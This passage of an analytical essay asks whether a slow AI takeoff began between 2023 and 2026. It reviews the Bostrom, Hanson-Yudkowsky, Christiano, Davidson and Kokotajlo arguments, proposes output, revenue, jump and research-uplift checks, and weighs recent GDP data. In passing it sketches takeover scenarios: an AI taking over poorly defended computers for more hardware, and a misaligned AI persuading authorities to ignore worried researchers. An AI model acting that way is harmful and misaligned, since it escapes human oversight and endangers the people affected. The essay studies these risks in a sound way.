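# Is a Slow AI Takeoff Already Under Way? Judging the Evidence from 2023 to 2026

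## What slow and fast takeoff meant before 2020

In AI safety research, a *takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from having modest effects on the world to being far more capable than humans and transforming it. Some researchers predicted a slow takeoff, in which AI would change the world gradually, over years, before it far surpassed people. Others expected little change until AI could improve itself, and then a sudden leap. In late 2026, AI earns large revenues, writes most of the leading laboratories' code and improves steadily from one model to the next. Whether this is the slow takeoff that the first group predicted depends on what they meant by the phrase, and before 2020 authors used it for very different things.

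*Superintelligence* is AI much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The *feedback loop*, also known as recursive self-improvement, begins once AI can do useful AI research. The research produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. Later disputes were mostly about how much AI would change the world before this loop took hold, and how sudden and extreme the changes would be afterwards.

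### Bostrom's definitions by duration

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known early definitions in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, based on how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The duration limits how people can respond. Decades would give them time to negotiate treaties and build new institutions, but in a takeoff of a few hours they could rely only on what they had prepared beforehand.

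Bostrom also offered a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so higher recalcitrance means each unit of effort adds less intelligence. If both stay constant, intelligence rises linearly. If the AI itself supplies the effort, so that optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence, the growth rate depends on recalcitrance. Growth is exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, linear if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, because the two effects cancel, and faster than exponential if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Bostrom called the point at which most of the effort comes from the AI itself the *crossover*. The equation is compatible with all three of his durations, and choosing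 between them requires knowing how recalcitrance behaves around the crossover, which nobody had measured.

### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

The disagreement was already several years old by then. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had debated it on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for extremely rapid self-improvement by an AI.

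Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Bursts of mutual improvement do occur, but they usually run out quickly, and Hanson counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

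The closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team was skilled, had the right ideas and was years ahead of nearly everyone, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. A small group of AI minds improving themselves in private would lack that community, as UberTool would.

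Yudkowsky thought the analogy missed what was new about self-improving AI. Engelbart's tools helped engineers but didn't change their brains. In Yudkowsky's account, almost all past progress came from a "protected" process that made improvements but did not itself change much. Natural selection improved animals while its own cycle of mutation and selection stayed much the same, and people built up science with the same kind of brains the first farmers had. An AI that could rewrite its own design would have no such protected level, so Yudkowsky refused to extend historical growth curves past its arrival. A series of drugs that each added five IQ points might plausibly bring the economy's doubling time to about seven years, but Yudkowsky saw no reason why a self-improving AI should follow any timetable drawn from economic history.

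Hanson replied that this theory fitted the record badly. If changes to the deepest level mattered most, the appearance of humans should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three jumps look similar in size. He also pointed out that an AI able to change its own workings would not necessarily know how to improve them.

The label "slow" fits Hanson's side poorly, because he extrapolated from earlier growth modes to an economy that doubles about once a month. He doubted that the change would be *local*, with one project pulling away from everyone else, because competitors copy each other, share standards and buy each other's inputs. Late in the debate, Hanson remarked that if a foom lasted two years and was visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that this would still be a local foom, and that keeping a secret for two years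 is difficult but hardly unheard-of. On his view, then, a takeoff could last two years and still be the dangerous kind.

### Why Yudkowsky expected a leap

Yudkowsky set out the main argument in a December 2008 post, *Hard Takeoff*. It starts from compound interest. A constant investment in bonds pays a constant return, so the total *y* grows linearly, *y* = *mt*, where *t* is time and *m* the rate of return. If the investor spends the returns on more bonds, then *dy/dt* = *my* and the total grows exponentially, as *e*<sup>*mt*</sup>. Human brains had already produced roughly exponential progress without changing themselves. Yudkowsky argued that once AI did the work of improving AI, each improvement would affect the rate of further improvement, and progress would either peter out, as improvements stopped yielding further improvements, or accelerate explosively ("go FOOM"). A gentle course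 between the two would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a narrow range that Yudkowsky called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

In the comments, one reader objected that *m* can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast from slow. The reader was right about the mathematics, since an exponential with a small *m* looks like ordinary economic growth. The forecast therefore has to rest on separate reasons to expect a sudden jump, and the post contains several. Another reader asked how someone who disclaims quantitative prediction could know that a foom might take a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that it is easier to estimate the size of a keyhole than to predict a trajectory, and that the speeds humans find comfortable are a small part of the possible range.

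The best known of them is the comparison with chimpanzees, who share about 95% of human DNA but have built nothing comparable to what humans have. Yudkowsky took this as weak evidence that general intelligence has a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone adds the last gear. The post concedes that the two lineages split long enough ago for many smaller adaptations to accumulate.

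Yudkowsky also argued that more computing power could suddenly speed up an AI's self-improvement. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need another fifty years to make the changes it had planned. If it took over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rented a bigger cloud, the same algorithm would run on vastly more hardware. Processors in 2008 also ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, so whoever first worked out how to make computers think might get a great deal of fast thought at once. But Yudkowsky placed the decisive break at the point where AI understands AI theory as human researchers do, and could rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own source code.

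Yudkowsky used a pile of uranium to show how a small change can have a large effect. If each neutron produces on average 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, about one neutron in 22,000 is left after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over the same period. Someone who had watched only the first pile would have no warning that an almost identical one could grow this much.

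The world before the leap could therefore look quite normal. *Hard Takeoff* says that "our present life is no good indicator of things to come." Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, recalls the typical scenario of those years, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky gave the timescale as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". In 2021 he wrote that economic growth would stay at around 5% a year, because regulation and slow adoption hold back weaker AI, and then the world would end abruptly, without any period of explosive growth first.

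### Christiano's "Takeoff speeds"

By 2018 the most prominent defender of gradual change was Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI. His essay *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), published on the blog *The Sideways View*, revived parts of Hanson's case and added a definition that people could in principle check. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano expected the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before any two-year doubling. In a fast takeoff, the first one-year doubling, or an AI takeover, comes without an earlier four-year doubling.

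A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the modern world economy's growth rate, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be much more than a mild technological boom. Other researchers soon pointed out drawbacks of using world output as the measure, but it gave the two sides something definite to disagree about. Yudkowsky later accepted the test, on the understanding that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days would count as the first one-year doubling, and predicted that no four-year doubling would come before it.

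The argument for slow takeoff has two premises. The first is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. The second is that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If both hold, very powerful AI would visibly change the world before incredibly powerful AI existed. As an illustration, Christiano suggested that AI might bring 50% annual growth before it brought 100%, and thought the gap between the two would likely be years rather than months or decades.

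Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff is partly economic. Suppose a group can raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world. Christiano argued that it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half that sum six months earlier, train a less capable AI that could still transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. Investors who foresee such profits leave few large gains for a single project to capture.

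Takeoff speed matters for planning mainly because it affects what the world is like when the strongest AI systems appear. Many people in AI safety pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else). Christiano expected that weaker AI would already have caused upheaval by then, and that governments, armies and companies would have been reacting to it for some time.

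Christiano considered the chimpanzee comparison the best argument for a fast takeoff. If early general AI resembled a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and a fast takeoff would probably follow. But he argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science or run an economy. Developers will select AI for usefulness at every stage, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, found that large jumps in technological progress have been rare. It then examined reasons why AGI (artificial general intelligence) might be an exception, starting with human evolution. Christiano also acknowledged exceptions and named nuclear weapons as the biggest.

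Yudkowsky was not persuaded. Evolution produced humans through a modest change to an ape, and he thought this showed, however it came about, that such steps exist for AI developers to find. He also saw no way to infer from a general preference for smooth curves how long any intermediate stage would last.

That last point also applies to Christiano's treatment of the feedback loop. He argues that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. The uranium pile also passes through a mediocre stage, but quickly. The premise that a weaker version comes first is hard to deny, but Christiano's argument also requires that version to be around for years and to be useful enough in that time to double the economy. For this, he relies on the record of other technologies and on investors' incentives, neither of which settles how a technology that improves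 itself will behave.

Christiano dealt with the remaining arguments for a jump more briefly:

| Argument for a sudden jump | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|
| AGI could arrive as a side effect of other work, before anyone invests heavily in it. | People will see AGI coming and invest heavily. |
| AGI depends on one missing insight, a "secret sauce". | Few technologies have worked this way, and past AI applications have depended comparatively little on key insights. |
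| Capability explodes once an AI is universal, meaning able to learn anything given time. | Designers will seek universality as soon as it is useful, so the first universal systems will be weaker than humans. |
| Understanding "clicks" all at once. | Christiano did not yet understand the argument and was unsure there was anything in it. |
| Powerful AI will spread much faster than today's AI. | AI of intermediate power will take an intermediate time to spread. |
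| A newly trained model could be far stronger than anything before it. | Someone will have trained a slightly worse model first. |

Although Christiano is known as a slow takeoff proponent, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

### Why "slow" misleads

Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or longer. In Christiano's slow takeoff, the four-year doubling of economic output and the one-year doubling after it could be over in about five years, which Bostrom would call moderate. The comparison is rough, because Bostrom timed the growth of machine intelligence and Christiano timed the growth of the economy, but the gap between a few years and a few decades is too wide for that difference to explain.

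Christiano argued that a slow takeoff would bring large effects from AI sooner, although the word "slow" suggests that they come late. He titled one section "Slower takeoff means faster progress". If superintelligence arrived in 2040, for example, 2036 could still look fairly ordinary under a fast takeoff, whereas under Christiano's slow takeoff AI would probably have transformed the economy by then. Yudkowsky objected that this holds the date of superintelligence fixed, while people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later. The objection is fair, because a slow takeoff puts large effects earlier relative to superintelligence but not necessarily at an earlier date.

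Continuous progress, meaning improvement without jumps far above the earlier trend, can still be very fast. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at the scale of a millimeter but too steep to ski safely. The forecast he discusses, by the researcher Tom Davidson, has AI going from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becoming significantly superhuman within another year. Because people keep taking "slow" to mean "far off", *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp".

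The AI of 2026 is still hard to classify at a glance, because both views allow for years of gradual progress. Christiano predicted useful and profitable AI on the way to a four-year doubling of world output, but such AI could be on sale for years before output grew nearly that fast. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* allows for an AI that improves itself slowly for a long time before something pushes it over the threshold. Steady improvement and rising revenue are therefore weak evidence by themselves. We also need to know how large the effects are, and whether they are growing fast enough to double the world economy in four years while AI is still well short of superintelligence.

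## Turning the definitions into checks that can be made now

Christiano's definition depends on which comes first, a four-year doubling of world output or a one-year doubling. Neither has happened yet, so nothing observed in 2026 can show whether the takeoff is slow by this definition. The takeoff will have been slow if output doubles between 2030 and 2034 and again during 2035, and fast if output grows by its usual few percent a year until 2035 and then doubles in twelve months. Everything that has happened so far is consistent with both futures, and with one in which AI never raises growth that much.

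Christiano's definition separates slow takeoff from fast only if "before" means that the four-year interval ends before the one-year interval begins. This is because an economy that doubles in one year has normally also doubled over the four years ending with that year. If the first one-year doubling begins in January 2030, a slow takeoff requires the four-year doubling to have begun by January 2026. So if superintelligence remakes the economy within two or three years, as some people expect, a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense is almost ruled out, however gradual AI progress has felt.

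A four-year doubling might also be hard to recognize at the start. Growth of 5%, 15%, 25% and 35% in successive years doubles output, but the first year would look like a mild boom.

We therefore need a weaker reading of the claim that a slow takeoff is "already under way". A reasonable one is that the process Christiano expected to produce the four-year doubling has begun, meaning that AI of intermediate power exists, its effects grow with its abilities, and superintelligence is still some way off. The arguments from before 2020 imply four things to look for.

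### Four checks

The *output check* follows from the definition. Christiano expected world output to double over eight years before it first doubled over two, and an eight-year doubling takes growth of about 9% a year. World growth should therefore climb towards 9%, and then towards the 19% needed for a four-year doubling, before anything more dramatic happens.

The *revenue check* comes from Christiano's premise that slightly weaker AI would already be almost as transformative, and that investors would pay for it. In 2023 he estimated that general AI, meaning large models that can do many kinds of work, would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive, so automating the entire economy would look like a continuation of the earlier trend. Whether revenue is on course for that depends on when full automation comes. An industry that earns $100 billion a year and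 triples its revenue annually needs a little over four years to reach $10 trillion. If full automation arrived after two years, the industry would be earning $900 billion, under 1% of a world economy of about $100 trillion, and the rest of the increase would be sudden.

The *jump check* is whether AI capabilities rise without sudden breaks from the trend. AI Impacts measures the size of a break by how many years of past progress would have produced the same gain. If a test score has been rising by 10 points a year and a new model adds 40 points at once, the jump equals four years of progress. Extrapolating the trend takes judgment, because a few data points may fit both a straight line and an exponential curve, and a new result far above the line can lie on the curve.

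The *research check* concerns the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Christiano argued that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. If so, *uplift*, the factor by which AI tools multiply a research team's output, should pass through modest values such as 1.2 and 2 before it reaches 10 or 100. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains and possible discontinuities. They add that the AI laboratories are best placed to measure it, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs will be far less reliable.

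### How much a passed check should count

A passed check supports slow takeoff only to the extent that the same result would be less likely before a fast one. The *likelihood ratio* measures this support. It is the probability of the observation if takeoff will be slow, divided by its probability if takeoff will be fast. Multiplying the earlier odds of slow versus fast takeoff by this ratio gives the new odds, so even an impressive observation leaves the odds unchanged if its ratio is 1.

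Christiano worked through an example in 2023, when he guessed that general AI would earn about $1 billion that year. Under slow takeoff, revenue was practically certain to pass that figure at some point. Under fast takeoff, he supposed that AI's yearly economic impact before the leap could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Two of the six steps lie below $1 billion, so the leap would already have come in a third of the fast-takeoff cases. The likelihood ratio in favor of slow takeoff is therefore 1 divided by 2/3, or 1.5. At $100 billion, four of the six steps lie below that figure, and the ratio is 3.

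Suppose someone starts with Christiano's odds of about two to one for slow takeoff, a probability of about 67%. Revenue of $1 billion raises the odds to three to one (75%), and revenue of $100 billion raises them to six to one (86%). Someone who started at 1% would still be below 3%. Two people can therefore agree on the revenue figures and the likelihood ratio and still disagree almost as much as before.

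Steven Byrnes objected to the calculation, arguing that a belief in fast takeoff doesn't imply any forecast of how much ordinary AI software will earn first, just as the law of conservation of energy doesn't imply a half-life for tritium. Christiano answered that a fast takeoff requires that weaker AI *not* transform the world beforehand, so anyone who expects one must put some limit on weaker AI's impact. That seems right, but the limit could be very high. Someone who always expected weaker AI's revenue to level off between $1 trillion and $10 trillion has no reason to change their view when it reaches $100 billion. The revenue check therefore becomes a strong test only when revenue reaches the trillions.

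The output check is lopsided in a different way. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript in which Yudkowsky comments on Christiano's essay line by line, Yudkowsky says world output tends to return to its trend when disturbed. He gives housing as an example of how regulation holds growth back, since places that restrict house building would also stop AI from building houses. Growth of 9% a year would therefore seriously surprise him and be strong evidence for slow takeoff. Ordinary growth is much less informative for now, because Christiano also expected it until a few years before the one-year doubling. It will become stronger evidence against slow takeoff as AI gets closer to superintelligence.

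A failed jump check would be more informative than a passed one. Yudkowsky guaranteed that after any fast takeoff, people could look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one. He also pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which added little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in playing strength. A smooth record of capabilities is therefore likely before a slow or a fast takeoff, and can even continue during a fast one. A large break on a broad measure of ability would be harder for the continuity camp to explain, though a break on a single narrow test would matter less.

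Modest uplift is also consistent with a fast takeoff. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, a laboratory first uses an AI tentatively to help build smaller AIs. Its successor then improves itself, the excited staff give it ten times the computing power, and progress is rapid from there. Yudkowsky suggested that mediocre self-improvement might precede great self-improvement by a month, or possibly an hour. Several years of slowly rising uplift would therefore be stronger evidence of a slow takeoff than any single measurement.

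The four checks partly measure the same thing, because a better model can raise revenue, test scores and research output at the same time. Working out a ratio for each check and multiplying the four together would therefore be a mistake.

### Davidson's starting line

In his 2023 forecasting report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, so a plumber's work includes some too. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from adapting their systems and routines to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone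 who now does those tasks.

Davidson calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach 5%, while at 50% AI might already have transformed the world. About half of the world's $100 trillion output goes to labor, so automating a fifth of that work is worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Automating 1% would have been worth about $500 billion, but estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so Davidson estimated that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks at the time.

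One weakness of that estimate is that market size reflects what customers have already bought, whereas the definition concerns what they could adopt within a year. AI might therefore cross the starting line while its revenue was still far below $10 trillion. Discussing the report on Astral Codex Ten in 2023, Alexander wasn't sure whether AI could already do 20% of jobs. The gap between his doubt and Davidson's figure shows how hard it is to place the line. Davidson lists other problems too, including the new tasks the economy keeps creating and the cost of running the AI.

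Davidson then estimates how long takeoff will last, using *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms. Davidson guesses that training AI able to do every cognitive task needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them. With human investment alone, effective compute would grow about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. In the best-guess simulation, AI also helps with research and raises the money available for it, and takeoff lasts about five years. When Davidson let the uncertain inputs vary, the median fell to about three years, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

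How fast a takeoff appears depends on when we start counting. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gives a takeoff of under three years about a 50% chance when measured across the whole economy, but only about 30% when measured in AI research and development. AI will probably automate much of its own research before it can do 20% of all work, so the research measure starts earlier and includes more of the slow early period.

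Under Davidson's definition, takeoff is already under way if AI has crossed the 20% line but has not yet reached 100%. If there is a sharp threshold for general intelligence, AI should pass from 20% to 100% very quickly, so each year it spends in between makes such a threshold less likely.

### Kokotajlo's case against world output

Davidson considered measuring takeoff by how long economic growth takes to rise from 5% a year to 30%, but noted that AI might improve explosively while bottlenecks delayed its effect on output. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that what matters for safety is the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He argued that this point may come years before output accelerates.

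Faster economic growth and the point of no return may require different AI abilities and follow them after different delays. To speed up the world economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design new products, test them and build factories. Gaining political power might require much less. One very capable AI could be the power behind a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. An AI with bad aims might only need to persuade the authorities to keep ignoring a small group of worried researchers. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI for themselves, so that it hardly affected the economy.

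Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. Many societies had lost control of their future long before faster growth was visible in world output.

Kokotajlo also described two futures in which Christiano's definition gives the wrong answer. In one, weaker AI is very profitable, everyone is alarmed, and many projects compete, but adoption takes so long that economic growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%. This counts as a fast takeoff, although the world had years of warning. In the other, a government project suddenly produces a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It soon overcomes its opponents, but its cost and the remaining restrictions slow its economic effects so much that output doubles over four years before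 it doubles in one. This counts as a slow takeoff, although people lost control almost at once. Kokotajlo would judge slowness by whether the period before the point of no return has smaller failures to learn from, varied AI systems, widespread awareness of the risk, several leading projects and a world already in upheaval.

Kokotajlo later reported that Christiano was not convinced and still expected output to accelerate first, because AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did, and companies could deploy them widely in the months or years before much better versions arrived. This reply is plausible for software but weaker for hospitals, construction and other work where permits and physical equipment set the pace. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes a paper by the economist Jones, finding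 that AI's effects on growth could stay relatively modest for years, even a couple of decades. If so, weak growth is poor evidence that AI itself is weak.

The colonial precedent also now looks somewhat weaker. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, one participant conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported part of the argument less well than they had thought. Another suggested watching the share prices of companies such as Google, because investors may anticipate profits long before output changes. We still can't infer safety from slow growth, for the reasons Kokotajlo gives. But his argument does much less to weaken the output check as evidence for a slow takeoff, because a rise to 9% would still be hard to explain without very powerful technology.

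### Which prices to use

Measured output growth also depends on which prices statisticians use to value goods. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, imagines an economy that makes three units each of apples and brass, all priced at $1. A new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents and raises its production to 15 units, while the price and production of apples stay the same. At the old prices, output rises from $6 to $18, a factor of 3. At the new prices, it rises from $3.30 to $4.50, a factor of 1.36. If this happened in one year, it would count as a one-year doubling only at the old prices.

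A technology may add less to measured growth the more it improves. If the price of brass had fallen by a factor of 10,000 and production had still reached 15 units, growth at the new prices would have been about 0.04%. Wentworth concludes that measured output mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, and could look smooth even after a huge jump in AI. Such a jump would not make paintings by the old masters any easier to produce, for example.

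The best reply is that official statistics no longer depend on one year's prices. The United States switched in 1996 to *chaining*, which combines the growth factors at the old and new prices and links each year to the next. The American method takes the geometric mean of the two factors, which for apples and brass is about 2.02, just enough for a doubling. Wentworth acknowledges the change but thinks the same problem remains over long periods, since a good that keeps getting cheaper eventually gets little weight. For a takeoff that lasts a few years, chaining should capture much of the initial surge. The economist Philip Trammell similarly argues that statisticians could in principle fix the most common complaints about output, such as its omission of free goods and health, but warns that future growth may still not track future prosperity.

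A measure of physical technology would avoid the problem of prices. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes counting how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics make in each calendar year once AI automates their research. People who expect a fast takeoff think little will change in those fields during the rapid software improvement, and that centuries of progress will then follow within months. On the slow view, AI must also automate the physical production behind it, so signs should appear in the physical world before AI can do all of a scientist's work. That makes factories and laboratories worth watching alongside the four checks:

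| Check | What passing looks like | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Output | World growth climbs towards 9% a year, then 19%. | Adoption can lag for years, control may be lost first, and the result depends on prices. |
| Revenue | General AI is on course to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before full automation. | Large revenue is possible before a fast takeoff, and the trend may have too little time to continue. |
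| Jumps | New models stay close to the earlier trend on broad measures of ability. | Smooth progress can still be very fast, and the choice of measure can hide or create a jump. |
| Research | Uplift rises by degrees and spends years at modest values. | The feedback loop may pass quickly from weak to strong, and outsiders see little of the data. |

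## Checking world output and productivity

World output currently grows by about 3% a year. The output check comes down to whether that rate has begun to climb.

### The arithmetic of doubling

To double in *n* years, an economy has to grow by an average of 2<sup>1/*n*</sup> − 1 a year. That is 18.9% for a doubling in four years, 9.1% for eight years and 4.4% for sixteen. At 3%, doubling takes about 23 years. Two invented growth paths, both starting from an output of 100, show how the definition works:

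| Year | Path A: growth | Path A: output | Path B: growth | Path B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 104 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 8% | 112 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 20% | 135 | 5% | 111 |
| 4 | 50% | 202 | 20% | 134 |
| 5 | 100% | 404 | 100% | 267 |

On path A, output grows by a factor of 2.02 in four years and then doubles in the fifth, so the takeoff is slow. On path B, output grows by a factor of only 1.34 in the first four years, so the takeoff is fast. If output on path A had grown by 48% in year 4 instead of 50%, the factor would have been 1.99 and the takeoff would have counted as fast, though hardly anyone would have noticed the difference. Path A also fails to meet Christiano's expectation that output will double over eight years before it doubles over any two. If growth had been 3% a year before year 1, output would have risen by only 56% in the eight years to the end of year 3, and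 would then have tripled in the next two.

The two paths give different amounts of warning. World growth of 8% would be faster than anything in modern experience, and on path A it comes two full years before the doubling year begins. On path B, 5% growth in year 3 would look like an ordinary good year. The first unmistakable sign would be the 20% growth in year 4, but statisticians would publish that figure after the one-year doubling had started.

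### Whether history has ever skipped a step

An exception to Christiano's pattern would be a period in which the world economy doubled in *n* years without having doubled earlier in 4*n* years or less. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) found two apparent exceptions in estimates of world output since prehistory. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. It also doubled in the six thousand years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, very probably without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. At the pace of growth just before that period, a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years.

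A third candidate narrowly fails to qualify. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before that, partly because it shrank between 1100 and 1300. But it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, so the slower doubling still came first.

On these figures, the Industrial Revolution did not skip the slower doubling, which supports Christiano's view. But the older exception coincides with the beginning of farming, one of the few changes that moved the world economy to a new rate of growth, and people who expect a fast takeoff think AI will be another. The data for that era are also poor. AI Impacts took its figures from Wikipedia, which relies mostly on one economist's 1998 estimates, and estimates thousands of years apart cannot show whether growth rose gradually in between. The study suggests that skipping the slower doubling is unusual, but it provides little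 evidence about how likely this is when the economy moves to a new rate of growth.

### Growth in 2025 and 2026

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes the most widely used figures for world growth. In October 2026 it estimated growth of 3.5% for 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). Part of the dip in 2026 is due to war in the Middle East, which closed the Strait of Hormuz, a route that used to carry about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. The IMF estimates that the closure reduced growth in 2026 by about 0.3 percentage points, after other producers and stocks made up for much of the lost oil. Without the closure, the 2026 forecast would be about 3.4%, which is still an ordinary rate of growth.

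ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the IMF also credits the AI boom with offsetting some of the damage from expensive oil and gas. World growth would probably be lower without AI. The effect is concentrated in a few places, since the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment.

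The United States is the obvious place to look for an early acceleration. Its output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so the economy grew about 1% during the third quarter. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) gives the average annual rate since 1947 as 3.1%.

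Even if the United States kept growing at 4.3% a year, its output would take more than sixteen years to double. Growth also hasn't been rising steadily. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows annual rates of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth. The IMF expects U.S. growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027.

### Building data centers and using AI

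AI can raise output in two ways that have very different implications for takeoff. Companies' spending on data centers, chips and software counts as output while they are building. People who use AI may also produce more per hour.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on an American data center, of which $6 billion pays for imported chips. The national accounts add $10 billion for investment and subtract $6 billion for imports, so American output rises by $4 billion. If the company builds an identical center the next year, output stays at the higher level but doesn't rise further. If it then stops building, output falls by $4 billion. If AI instead lets the staff of a company with $40 billion of output produce 10% more, that also adds $4 billion, but the gain lasts as long as they use the AI, without further construction.

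The recent American figures include a lot of the first kind of growth. The government initially estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%, and Brown attributes the upward revision to the AI buildout, software investment and consumer spending. When the initial estimate came out, Econbrowser noted that AI investment was contributing a lot, but that its net effect was smaller because so much of the equipment was imported. The main difference from the previous quarter was that companies had added to their inventories of unsold goods.

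Imports cancel out for the world as a whole, because the chips that America subtracts from its GDP as imports count as output in the countries that make them. The IMF expects South Korea's economy to grow by 3.3% in 2026, helped by foreign demand for semiconductors. The forecast world growth of 3.1% therefore already includes all spending on the building boom. *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026) reports that the IMF describes AI as a boost to demand so far and says it is not yet clear whether higher productivity will turn it into a boost to supply. If investors lost confidence in AI's profits, this contribution to growth could reverse.

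Construction still matters for the output check because Christiano's four-year doubling would involve an enormous amount of it. But current construction is based on what investors expect AI to earn, and it would look much the same if they were wrong.

### Has a productivity liftoff begun?

In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, argued in the *Financial Times* that the gains from AI had become visible. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) summarizes his argument. The US government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output seemed to be growing solidly. More output from about as many workers means higher productivity, and Brynjolfsson calculated that US productivity had grown roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous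 decade.

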